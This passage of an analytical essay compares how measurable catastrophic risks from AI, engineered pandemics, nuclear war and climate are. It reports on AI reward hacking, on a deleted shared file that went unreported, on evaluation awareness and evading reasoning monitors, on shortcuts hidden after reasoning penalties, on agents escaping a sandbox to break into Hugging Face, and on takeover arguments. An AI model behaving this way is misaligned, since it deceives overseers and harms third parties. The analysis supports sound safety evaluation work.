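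Sceptics doubt that such scenarios should drive policy. Arnold and Mauroni (2026), in *Possible Is Not Plausible*, contend that discussion of unconventional weapons has become detached from reality. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that research on AI and biological risk was immature and often speculative, though it predates the laboratory trial. Many trained biologists probably already have the necessary skills, yet almost none have tried to cause an epidemic, which is the best evidence that intent matters.

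Righetti's model shows how the two factors combine. In simplified form,

annual risk ≈ people able to act × share who try each year × chance that an attempt causes an epidemic

The baseline estimate is that 89,000 people are able to act and that 20% of attempts would cause an epidemic. An annual risk of 0.15% then implies that each of those people has, on average, about a one in 12 million chance of trying in a given year. With more helpful AI, the number able to act rises elevenfold, to 981,000, but the risk rises only about sevenfold because the newly able people are less likely to try. For the risk to stay the same, the share of able people who try would have to fall by about 90%.

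Low intent is therefore a good reason to think that the current risk is small, but it does little to justify ignoring a large increase in access. Nobody can measure intent at one in 12 million. AI companies see some attempts at misuse, and Panjabi reports that Anthropic recently disclosed five cases and banned the accounts. One involved a researcher studying how H5N1 bird flu adapts to mammals. Such counts depend on how closely a company monitors its users, and it may not be possible to tell from a request alone whether someone is dangerous or a legitimate scientist.

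### What governments can safely publish

Published indicators are most useful when governments have agreed in advance how to respond to them. In 2023, when H5N1 killed a girl in Cambodia and infected her father, Panjabi advised against alerting President Biden. Officials had already chosen sustained spread between people as the trigger for action, and the data showed no such spread. Panjabi wants similar triggers for AI and biology, such as proof that AI has substantially reduced the practical experience needed for dangerous work.

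Publishing information about biological risk can also help an attacker. The organisers of the 2022 forecasting exercise kept one question about biological risk out of the main tournament because they feared that discussing it could spread dangerous information. The project that counts high-containment laboratories, however, published an interactive map of them. Koblentz (2023), one of the project's founders, told Congress that the map was meant to improve transparency and educate the public and policymakers. Most of these buildings are hard to hide, so the map probably gives an attacker little new information, while neighbours and legislators learn that the laboratories exist.

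The conflict is sharper for other indicators because the most useful details are often the most sensitive. Naming a badly run laboratory or a careless DNA supplier, for example, could direct an attacker to it. But complete secrecy also protects officials and companies that neglect safety. A reasonable compromise is for independent inspectors to see the details, report specific weaknesses privately to those who can fix them, and publish totals. For DNA screening, governments could publish the share of orders that audited suppliers handle each year and the average result of their audits, without describing individual failures.

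## What AI safety can measure now

Testers can run an AI system thousands of times under the same conditions, which nobody can do with a pandemic or a nuclear crisis. AI safety therefore has many figures. By December 2026, the security company Gray Swan alone had published results for 78 models on 17 tests in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Most such figures measure what a system can do or how it behaves in a test, and few measure harm.

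### What the systems can do

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI system is able to do. The best-known measure of this kind is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task at which an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with software tools, should succeed half the time. METR measures length by how long the task takes a human expert. It tests each agent on tasks mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then fits a curve that can take the form

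chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon and β (beta) sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. An 80% chance of success requires (*t*/*h*)^β to equal 0.25. If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. If β is 0.5, it is only a sixteenth.

METR gives GPT-5, which it added in August 2025, a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Time horizons have doubled roughly every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). That pace would put the horizon at about 14 hours by late June 2026, when METR reported on GPT-5.6 Sol.

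METR got three estimates of that model's horizon because the model cheated on some tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports a horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these figures robust. Only 5 of its 228 tasks took humans 16 hours or longer, so it had few tasks long enough to test the strongest models.

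The growth rate of AI time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps the way degrees Celsius do. Time horizons are therefore better for ranking models than for judging how much more capable one is than another.

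AI models perform worse on real work than their benchmark scores suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. This is a strong objection to forecasts that treat the horizon as a measure of all work. METR doesn't treat it that way, since it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between types of work and warns that its tasks are cleaner than real jobs. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard at the research group Epoch AI, even though two of them top Epoch's capability index.

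METR has responded by adding longer and more open-ended tasks. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also states in its title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, METR staff judged none of the designs useful.

Capability evaluations help assess catastrophic risk mainly by ruling out disasters that are beyond a system's abilities. They offer less reassurance as scores rise. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a test on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted weaknesses. Both models broke through the network with their safeguards switched off. A high score doesn't show whether a system would attack a real network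 or whether its safeguards would hold. Low reliability also gives little protection if an attacker can keep trying and needs only one success.

### How fast AI research is speeding up

If AI speeds up AI research, developers have less time to prepare for each new level of capability. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

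The estimate comes mainly from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration.

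Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew the public graph and found that a one-off jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fitted the data quite well. Both readings involve acceleration, but they lead to different forecasts.

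The effect of faster capability research on risk depends on whether safety research speeds up too. Suppose developers need 12 months to build safeguards for the next level of capability, which would normally arrive in 18 months. If capability research doubles in speed and safety research doesn't, the new level arrives in nine months, three months before the safeguards. If both double in speed, the safeguards are ready three months before the new level arrives.

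METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows how such a measure can guide decisions. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because an early-warning threshold is useful only if developers reach it while the risk is still low.

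### How the systems behave in tests

Conduct tests measure what a system does when it has a choice. Gray Swan's test of reward hacking, or cheating to complete a task, covers 25 scenarios. An agent counts as cheating if, for example, it tampers with the scoring or crosses a boundary it should have respected. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared storage area. It deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report the deletion.

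The rates below come from Gray Swan and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
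| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Gray Swan lists this test under "loss of control", one of its four catastrophic risks. Linking the test to catastrophe means inferring serious misconduct from minor misconduct. Cawley (2026) makes this inference in its headline, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. An Anthropic study from August, cited by InternetUA, offers some experimental support, since models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. The study makes the link plausible, but it doesn't show how much the risk of catastrophe falls when a cheating rate drops from 8% to 0.8%.

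Cheating rates also vary a lot with the test. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that in July the AI Security Institute found cheating by all five models it examined on cybersecurity tasks, and that most didn't admit it when asked. The Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi (2026) reported rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

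*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an audit by the security firm Dreadnode in which 37.1% of successful runs by 22 models involved cheating. Earlier audits found 0.3% and 3.4%, although the audits didn't all count cheating in the same way. Telling models not to cheat, with explicit penalties, cut their tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more under some of the instructions.

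The most dangerous behavior may be too rare for any of these tests to detect. If a tester never sees a behavior in 1,000 runs, the 3/*n* bound excludes only rates above 0.3%. A behavior that occurred once in a million tasks would have about a 0.1% chance of appearing in that test, but if agents carried out ten million tasks a day, it would occur about ten times a day.

OpenAI also runs alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer and users intend. OpenAI reports in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of these tests. The new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Averaging these results would have hidden this decline in honesty.

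### When a system recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is an AI system's recognition that someone is testing it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, reports more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes this finding and the finding that the model was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

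If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the measured rate of misconduct is a mixture:

measured rate = *s* × rate when it recognises the test + (1 − *s*) × rate when it doesn't

where *s* is the share of tests that it recognises. Suppose a model never cheats in tests it recognises but cheats in 5% of all other tasks, including real work.

| Share of tests recognised | Measured cheating rate | Rate in real work |
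|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 5% |
| 60% | 2% | 5% |
| 80% | 1% | 5% |
| 84% | 0.8% | 5% |

The measured rate falls by more than four-fifths although nothing has changed for users. These figures are illustrative, and there is no evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra's low cheating rate arose this way. A model that recognises a test could also behave worse, if it treats the task as a puzzle in which any method is allowed. The example shows only that when models are getting better at recognising tests, a falling rate is not enough to show that their behaviour has improved.

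The concern extends beyond OpenAI. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its developer's work. According to a summary by the news aggregator PulseAugur, METR warned that evaluation awareness might weaken Anthropic's assessment of the model.

Developers can partly avoid the problem by monitoring agents as they do real work inside the company. But the monitoring also needs testing. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks examining OpenAI's internal system and found several new vulnerabilities, according to a summary on METR's updates page.

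### When the visible sign improves but conduct doesn't

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors can read it, but training can make it less revealing. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

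The first figure could be misleading. The following example starts with 1,000 shortcuts and assumes that both percentages cover the same set.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Openly discussed | 888 | 346 |
| Taken without mention | 112 | 198 |
| Total | 1,000 | 544 |

On this assumption, the total falls by 46% instead of 61%, and the number of unmentioned shortcuts rises by 77%. The real total may have fallen less or not at all, because a model can discuss a shortcut without taking it. Google cautioned that the drop in discussion of shortcuts didn't mean the model took fewer of them, and used the case to illustrate why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

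A safety score can also improve because a model has become more capable, even if its conduct is no safer. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Richard Ren and colleagues, scored dozens of models on general capability, using standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and compared those scores with the models' results on safety benchmarks. Many of the safety results rose closely with general capability, so a developer could present an ordinary gain in ability as progress on safety. Those benchmarks still had some use, since some harms come from incompetence, but they were poor measures of whether safety research was working.

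Newer tests of cheating partly avoid this problem, because a more capable agent can also be better at cheating. The AI Security Institute concluded that cheating depends heavily on how developers train a model, including alignment training, and not just on the model's ability, Zhidongxi reported. Still, the results overlap with capability. The two models at the top of Epoch AI's capability index, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, are both among the seven with the lowest cheating rates in Gray Swan's test. Better training by the same companies could explain this, or more capable models might hide their cheating better, which would lower the rate that testers see.

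### What has gone wrong outside the tests

Incident records come closest to measuring harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to InternetUA, the agents had escaped a controlled test environment and were looking for answers to the evaluation. METR later published an independent investigation of their behaviour.

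In the break-in, misconduct during a test became an attack on a real company. Like a nuclear false alarm, the break-in proves that a type of failure can happen, but it doesn't show how often it will happen or how bad it could get.

There are many smaller incidents. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the Reward Hacking in the Wild project, lists 3,607 user reports of agents misbehaving. An AI classifier rated 79% of them as negligible or minor and 121 (3.4%) as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. The project hasn't verified the reports, which come from public posts on sites such as GitHub and Hacker News.

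Like a count of COVID-19 cases, the number of reports depends on more than the underlying problem:

reports = tasks × incidents per task × share noticed × share reported

If people give agents ten times as many tasks and incidents per task fall by half, reports rise fivefold even though each task is safer. People may also notice a smaller share of incidents if agents learn to conceal what they did. METR warned in October that AI systems could start covering up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that developers should protect the tools that record agents' actions, treating them as critical security infrastructure.

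Serious cases inside AI companies are even harder to count, because outsiders usually depend on the company to disclose them. OpenAI published a short report on a breach of its research systems on 19 July. A company that investigates and publishes its incidents can look more dangerous than one that does neither.

### Grades for companies

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes an AI Safety Index in which independent experts grade companies. The December 2025 edition graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment and information sharing. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest overall grade, a C+. No company got more than a D for existential safety, the area that covers plans for controlling AI that could threaten humanity.

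The overall grade can therefore hide the area that matters most for catastrophe. On the usual US scale, where a B− is worth 2.7 and a D is worth 1, a company with a B− in five equally weighted areas and a D in the sixth would average

(5 × 2.7 + 1) ÷ 6 ≈ 2.4

which is about a C+. The index also shares a weakness with NTI's nuclear scores, since both rely heavily on published policies and reward disclosure. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face seven months after the company received one of the two best grades. One incident is too little to test an index, but it is a reason not to treat a relatively good grade as evidence that a company can control its systems.

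### Ability, conduct and harm

| Measure | What it concerns | What it leaves open about catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizons and cyber tests | Ability | Whether a system or its user would do harm, and whether safeguards would work |
| Research acceleration | How fast ability grows | Whether safeguards keep pace |
| Cheating rates and alignment tests | Conduct in tests | Whether conduct is the same in real use, especially when the stakes are high |
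| Incident records | Harm in the world, including near misses | How many cases nobody sees, and whether small ones predict large ones |
| AI Safety Index | Company policies and disclosure | Whether the policies work |

Ability scores can rise well before any harm occurs, so they do best on the timing test, but they don't show how likely the harm is. Incident records show real failures, though the worst failures may come with little warning. Conduct tests could in principle warn early and indicate how likely a system is to misbehave. But evaluation awareness and concealment can distort them more than the other measures, so a falling cheating rate is stronger evidence when monitoring of real work shows the same decline.

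## Whether AI safety's lack of outcome measures differs in kind

AI safety has many metrics, but none shows whether the chance of catastrophe is falling. Some researchers think this makes the field fundamentally different from older ones. That depends partly on which fields they compare it with, because AI safety looks much more unusual next to car safety than next to nuclear war prevention.

### The case for a difference in kind

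In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wished that AI safety research were more like car safety research. Carmakers crash test cars, and the results are a fairly good guide to real crashes. A fault that the tests miss usually leads to a handful of accidents and a recall.

Karnofsky gave four reasons why a good test result might be less reassuring for AI. A system that seems honest may only have learned to hide its deception, as the cyclist Lance Armstrong hid his doping. A system that behaves well under human control may change once it has power over people. The AI systems of 2022 were too weak to show the behaviour that worried him most, so studying them was like studying human medicine using only mice. Methods that work on systems of human ability might fail on far more capable ones. He didn't conclude that disaster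 was inevitable, and explained why in a sequel, *High-level hopes for AI alignment*.

John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) makes a similar argument about trial and error. Engineers usually build something, see what goes wrong and fix it, but Wentworth thinks this fails when problems stay hidden. For example, if a software company rewards developers for reducing error messages, they can earn the reward by turning the messages off. Customers still encounter the same faults, but managers can no longer see them. Wentworth thinks training AI systems on people's ratings of their behaviour also hides problems.

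Trial and error can also fail because nobody knows what to look for. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but its harm to people only became clear after decades of widespread use.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) that people can experiment safely only on AI systems too weak to kill everyone, and must then rely on the lessons from those experiments when handling systems that could. One of his comparisons is the Mars Observer, a NASA probe lost in 1993. The best guess is that fuel vapours leaked through a valve during 11 months in space and exploded when the engine restarted. Tests on Earth couldn't fully reproduce those conditions.

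These arguments give four reasons to treat AI as different: no accepted theory links measurements of AI to catastrophe, a system may behave differently when people test it, the technology changes faster than its measures, and the first great failure may leave no chance to try again. Karnofsky's examples of easier fields are cars, medicine, chemistry and software, where developers can run many trials and survive the failures. His contrast is convincing for those fields, but it doesn't show that AI risk is harder to measure than other catastrophic risks.

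### The case that the contrast is overstated

Some critics compare AI with industries that became safer by learning from failure. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, calls it "ahistorical" to treat AI as an outlier, because AI is the latest in a line of technologies that includes aviation, nuclear power, medicines and cybersecurity. Kasirzadeh and Balint Gyevnar reviewed 383 papers on AI safety and found that about two-thirds proposed or tested a specific way to reduce a risk, while only a very small fraction dealt with extinction. Kasirzadeh also answers the objection that today's fixes won't work on far more capable systems, pointing out that early aircraft inspections developed into strict safety rules over decades.

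This argument is good for ordinary harm but weaker for catastrophes, because aviation improved through many crashes, each of which investigators could study and use to reform the industry.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect organisations to give AI consequential tasks only after it has proved reliable in less important ones. They call deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one, because developers can examine a system's internals, use other AI systems to detect deception, and add safeguards outside the system. They also point out that safety and commercial success have gone together in self-driving cars, where Waymo leads on safety and its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and fell behind.

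*AI is not normal technology* objects that gradual effects would not show that AI belongs with past technologies. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face also casts doubt on the idea that systems earn trust through low-stakes tests, because the agents attacked a real company during a test.

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues take a middle position. They want AI developers, like aviation and medical device companies, to produce safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. But they think AI stands out for its potential to act on its own, progress explosively, behave adversarially and cause irreversible damage. They also note that tests can reveal a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out.

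Another objection is that other catastrophic risks also lack a record of outcomes to measure. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024) that, by definition, nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe. This applies to an engineered pandemic as much as to AI. The metrics people admire in other fields, such as measles vaccination coverage, mostly track ordinary harm.

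AI has outcome metrics for ordinary harm too. The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than the year before, and the 2025 count passed that total before the year ended, according to *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026). Narayanan and Kapoor caution that the database relies on news reports, so it reflects what journalists choose to cover.

Researchers have begun to predict how AI models will misbehave after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes giving unreleased models realistic requests based on real use. Across several GPT-5 models, this method predicted changes in misbehaviour after release much better than existing tests. Auditing the simulated conversations would also have revealed "calculator hacking", a new form of cheating in GPT-5.1, before the model's release. Nuclear planners have no equivalent, because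 everyone in an exercise knows that no missiles will be launched.

Rare and serious misconduct is harder to predict. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) reproduced the behaviours that led to the July break-in. Alignment tests don't currently cover most of these behaviours, and would probably have missed them even if they had, because testing takes so much time and skilled labour.

### Six risks compared

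The table rates how well each field's main measures track catastrophic risk, using the causal, timing and track-record tests. The ratings are judgements, and several would be higher for ordinary harm.

| Risk and main measures | Causal test | Timing test | Track-record test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change: emissions and temperature | Partial. Physics links emissions to warming, but the link from warming to mass death is much less certain. | Good. Warming usually comes decades before the worst harm, though some systems may pass a tipping point unnoticed. | Partial. Heatwaves and coral bleaching have increased with warming, but no global catastrophe has tested the link. |
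| Natural pandemics: cases, vaccine coverage and preparedness scores | Partial. A formula links immunity to outbreaks of a known disease, but routine coverage is a poor guide to a new one. | Partial. Coverage can fall long before an outbreak, but case counts lag behind a fast-spreading virus. | Partial. Measles provides many cases to check, but the link between preparedness scores and COVID-19 deaths depends on the data used. |
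| Engineered pandemics: DNA screening, laboratory counts and tests of AI assistance | Weak. Easier access raises the risk, but nobody can measure how many capable people intend to cause harm. | Partial. Gaps in screening can appear years before an attack, but a secret project may give no warning. | None. There is no confirmed engineered pandemic to check the measures against. |
| Nuclear war: warheads and alert levels | Weak. Warheads limit the possible damage, but no tested model links them to the chance of war. | Weak. Arsenals change over years, but a false alarm can become an emergency within minutes. | None. No nuclear war has occurred since 1945, and that record is compatible with very different levels of risk. |
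| Nuclear terrorism: material stocks and NTI scores | Partial. A bomb requires weapons-usable material, but national figures don't show how secure the weakest site is. | Partial. Missing security rules can come to light before a theft, but thieves have taken material unnoticed. | Weak. The known thefts are few and unrepresentative, and no group has carried out a nuclear attack. |
| AI: capability evaluations, conduct tests and incidents | Weak. Many disasters would require advanced abilities, but no accepted model turns test scores into a probability. | Partial. Abilities can appear in tests before they cause harm, but rapid progress shortens the warning. | Weak. Some tests have predicted everyday misconduct, but none has predicted a catastrophe. |

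No field rates well on all three tests. AI does no worse than nuclear war on any of them, and there is more everyday misconduct to check its measures against. Climate change does better on all three, largely because it has a physical theory.

### Physical theory

Climate science is the hardest case for critics who think the contrast is overstated. Because the laws of physics still apply at temperatures people have never experienced, scientists can calculate roughly how much the planet would warm under future emissions. They can also compare their models with past climates. AI researchers rely on trends, such as the growth in time horizons, but no accepted theory explains why these trends hold or when they will stop.

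For AI, even the direction of the link between capability and danger is uncertain, whereas more warming almost always means more danger. More capable AI systems could be more dangerous because they can do more, or safer because they make fewer mistakes. The two most capable models have some of the lowest measured cheating rates.

Climate theory helps much less with the final steps to a catastrophe. Economists' damage estimates diverge widely, and the number of deaths would also depend on trade and politics. Physics gives a good estimate of an intermediate step, which is a major advantage, but not of the probability of mass death.

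Theories of nuclear war have a similar gap, but earlier in the chain of events. Physicists can calculate the effects of an explosion, but nobody has a tested theory of how leaders respond to a convincing false alarm. Experts disagree about whether lower alert levels would make war more or less likely. The lack of a theory linking measures to the chance of catastrophe is therefore about as serious for nuclear war and engineered pandemics as it is for AI, and much less serious for climate change.

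Narayanan and Kapoor still see a difference between AI and nuclear war. They argue that a sound probability requires either a record of similar events or a precise model, and that AI risk has neither. They also call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could show this. Catastrophic misalignment is when an AI system acts against its developer's or user's intentions with disastrous results. An asteroid strike can be a speculative risk in the same sense. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. More observation is unlikely to settle whether there will be a nuclear war.

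Nuclear war is plainly possible, whereas an AI takeover may not be. But the chance of nuclear war is also hard to measure, because, as with an AI takeover, there is neither a useful historical record nor a precise model to estimate it from.

A lack of measures may affect which dangers people worry about. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who studies AI risk, observed that people concerned with existential risks worry more about those that are harder to analyse. He thought it could be reasonable to start with about a 10% chance that an unfamiliar danger would lead to disaster by default. If ten such estimates were accurate on average, we would expect research that settled all ten cases to find that nine would not lead to disaster by default. A lack of good measures is therefore a reason to investigate a danger, but not evidence that it is real.

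### Systems that respond to measurement

People evade measurement in many fields. Leonid Smirnov stole uranium in amounts small enough to pass as normal production losses. Karnofsky cites Volkswagen, which programmed engines to turn on their emission controls only during laboratory tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. Karnofsky guesses that regulators uncovered this by testing cars on the road and working out how the software cheated.

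Both methods may be insufficient for AI. Nobody can safely give a system a real opportunity to take over the world, and researchers still struggle to understand what happens inside these systems.

AI also differs from these cases because the system being tested could itself deceive testers by changing the behaviour they are trying to measure. A government can hide a warhead, but the warhead doesn't change when an inspector arrives. Training can make an AI system's behaviour more misleading even if the system doesn't intend to deceive, because it can reward behaviour that only looks good. For example, Google accidentally penalised a model's written reasoning, which made that reasoning less open about shortcuts.

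Testers do have some advantages over weapons inspectors, since they can rerun an AI system at will and examine its internals.

The effect of evaluation awareness depends on the test. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* found far less awareness in simulated use than in traditional evaluations, at rates close to those in real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) found that models did little better than chance at distinguishing real use from tests based on standard tasks. However, when researchers asked them to, two of the models could distinguish real use from tests of whether they would sabotage safety research. The tests most relevant to catastrophe may therefore be the easiest to recognise, because they involve unusual situations.

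Strategic behaviour is usually weaker in other fields because it comes from the people around the thing being measured, not from the thing itself. The best candidate for a difference in kind is therefore that an AI system can itself behave strategically. How much this matters depends on how AI systems fail. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, one reader argued that a system scheming for power could make the first failure final, whereas people could still correct a system that only cheats on tasks. Most of the misconduct testers have recorded is cheating on tasks, although a system that schemed successfully would leave little evidence.

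### Speed

AI abilities can grow while researchers build tests for them, much as infections spread before they appear in case counts. If AI time horizons double every four months and a test takes a year to build, the horizons grow eightfold before the test is ready. By contrast, the price of synthetic DNA has fallen about a hundredfold since 2000, or by half roughly every four years, so it would change only about 1.2-fold in a year. The comparison is rough because time horizons and prices are different kinds of quantity, but the gap is large.

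A new epidemic can outpace measurement just as badly, so counts arrive late, but health officials can usually keep using the same test for the virus. Rapid AI progress can make the tests themselves obsolete, because a more capable system may solve every task in an old test, recognise that it is being tested, or fail in a way that nobody thought to check. The problem is much weaker for nuclear arsenals and global temperature, which change over years or decades.

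AI progress has helped researchers by giving them systems in which they can study cheating and concealment directly. Karnofsky expected the earlier lack of such systems to be temporary, but he also feared that by the time they existed, companies would be moving too fast to make good use of the research. The recent acceleration of AI research makes that fear more plausible.

Narayanan and Kapoor raise a related difference in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). Nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck that governments can control. They argue that AI has no equivalent because its core techniques are widely known and competitors can match the most advanced systems within months. This makes dangerous AI harder to contain, but it is weaker evidence that the risk is harder to measure. Total uranium tonnage is easier to estimate than the spread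 of AI skills, yet it is a poor guide to the chance of nuclear terrorism.

### Learning before the first catastrophe

Carlsmith accepts that AI could create a "first critical try", the first time a system could take over the world if it chose to. But he argues that having only one chance doesn't by itself make something dangerous. A small experiment near a supervolcano would also be a critical try if it could set off an eruption that killed everyone, but it would be extremely unlikely to do so. People also succeed at some hard tasks the first time, such as landing on the moon, by practising in similar conditions with less at stake. For AI, the important question is whether people can learn enough about stronger systems from the failures of weaker ones.

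Yudkowsky agrees that having only one chance is common. He compares AI with the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France started building in 1929 using lessons from the First World War. In 1940 German forces came through the Ardennes forest, and France fell before it could use what it had learned. But he notes that French leaders had ignored some war games that suggested this could happen. So a safe test did reveal the weakness, and France failed partly because its leaders didn't act on it.

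Readers asked in the comments whether an asteroid or extreme global warming would also give humanity only one chance. One reader replied that an asteroid is more like a deadline, since there might be time for several attempts to deflect it. The reader argued that launching a superintelligent AI system is different because the system itself could prevent a second attempt.

The commenters also disagreed about how much people can learn beforehand. One quoted Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who expects experiments to teach people a lot. Yudkowsky's defenders replied that the question is whether people will learn enough. Both claims could be true, because if an advanced system had 20 independent flaws, each fatal if missed, developers could find most of them through experiments and still miss one.

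| Chance of finding each flaw | Chance of finding all 20 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

Someone who found 95% of the flaws would have learned a lot, but disaster would still follow about two times in three. The example is pessimistic because it ignores other safeguards that might contain a flaw. The number of flaws is also invented, and nobody knows the real one.

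Another commenter pointed out that surviving the first critical try isn't enough, because more powerful systems will follow. Suppose the chance of disaster is 10% for the first system and 10% ÷ *n* for the *n*th. If the risks are independent, disaster becomes certain in the long run, because the sum of 1/*n* grows without limit. If the chance falls faster, as 10% ÷ *n*², the chance of surviving every system is about 84%. The same arithmetic applies to a series of nuclear crises.

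Wentworth, replying to critics of *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, put the chance that trial and error will fail to align advanced AI at close to 1. One critic objected that trial and error can work to different degrees, and that arguments like Wentworth's come nowhere near justifying this confidence. The critic is more persuasive, because although hidden problems and slow feedback are real, examples such as leaded petrol don't show how often they will make trial and error fail in AI development.

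The worst nuclear and biological catastrophes could be just as final as an AI takeover. People in all three fields also have to learn what they can from smaller failures. US commanders changed their procedures after the false warnings of 1980, but no drill can show how a president would respond to a convincing warning in a real crisis. Learning from smaller failures could be harder with AI, because a system might have a reason to behave differently once people can no longer correct it.

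### Evidence that could change the answer

If a behavioural test predicted later incidents, especially serious ones at several companies, that would be some evidence against a difference in kind. Researchers would need to publish their forecasts in advance. Simulated deployment is a promising start, but the calculator hacking example is something an audit would have found, not a forecast made at the time. It also concerns everyday cheating. A more convincing test would predict misconduct as serious and unexpected as the Hugging Face break-in.

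Reliable detection of hidden aims would also weaken the case for a difference in kind. Karnofsky suggested training some AI systems to deceive so that researchers could study them. Auditors could then try to find those systems among ordinary ones. If they caught all 60 deceptive systems in a test with few false alarms, the 3/*n* bound would exclude a miss rate above 5%. This would be strong evidence that auditors could detect the types of deception tested, though a system that developed hidden aims by itself might be harder to catch.

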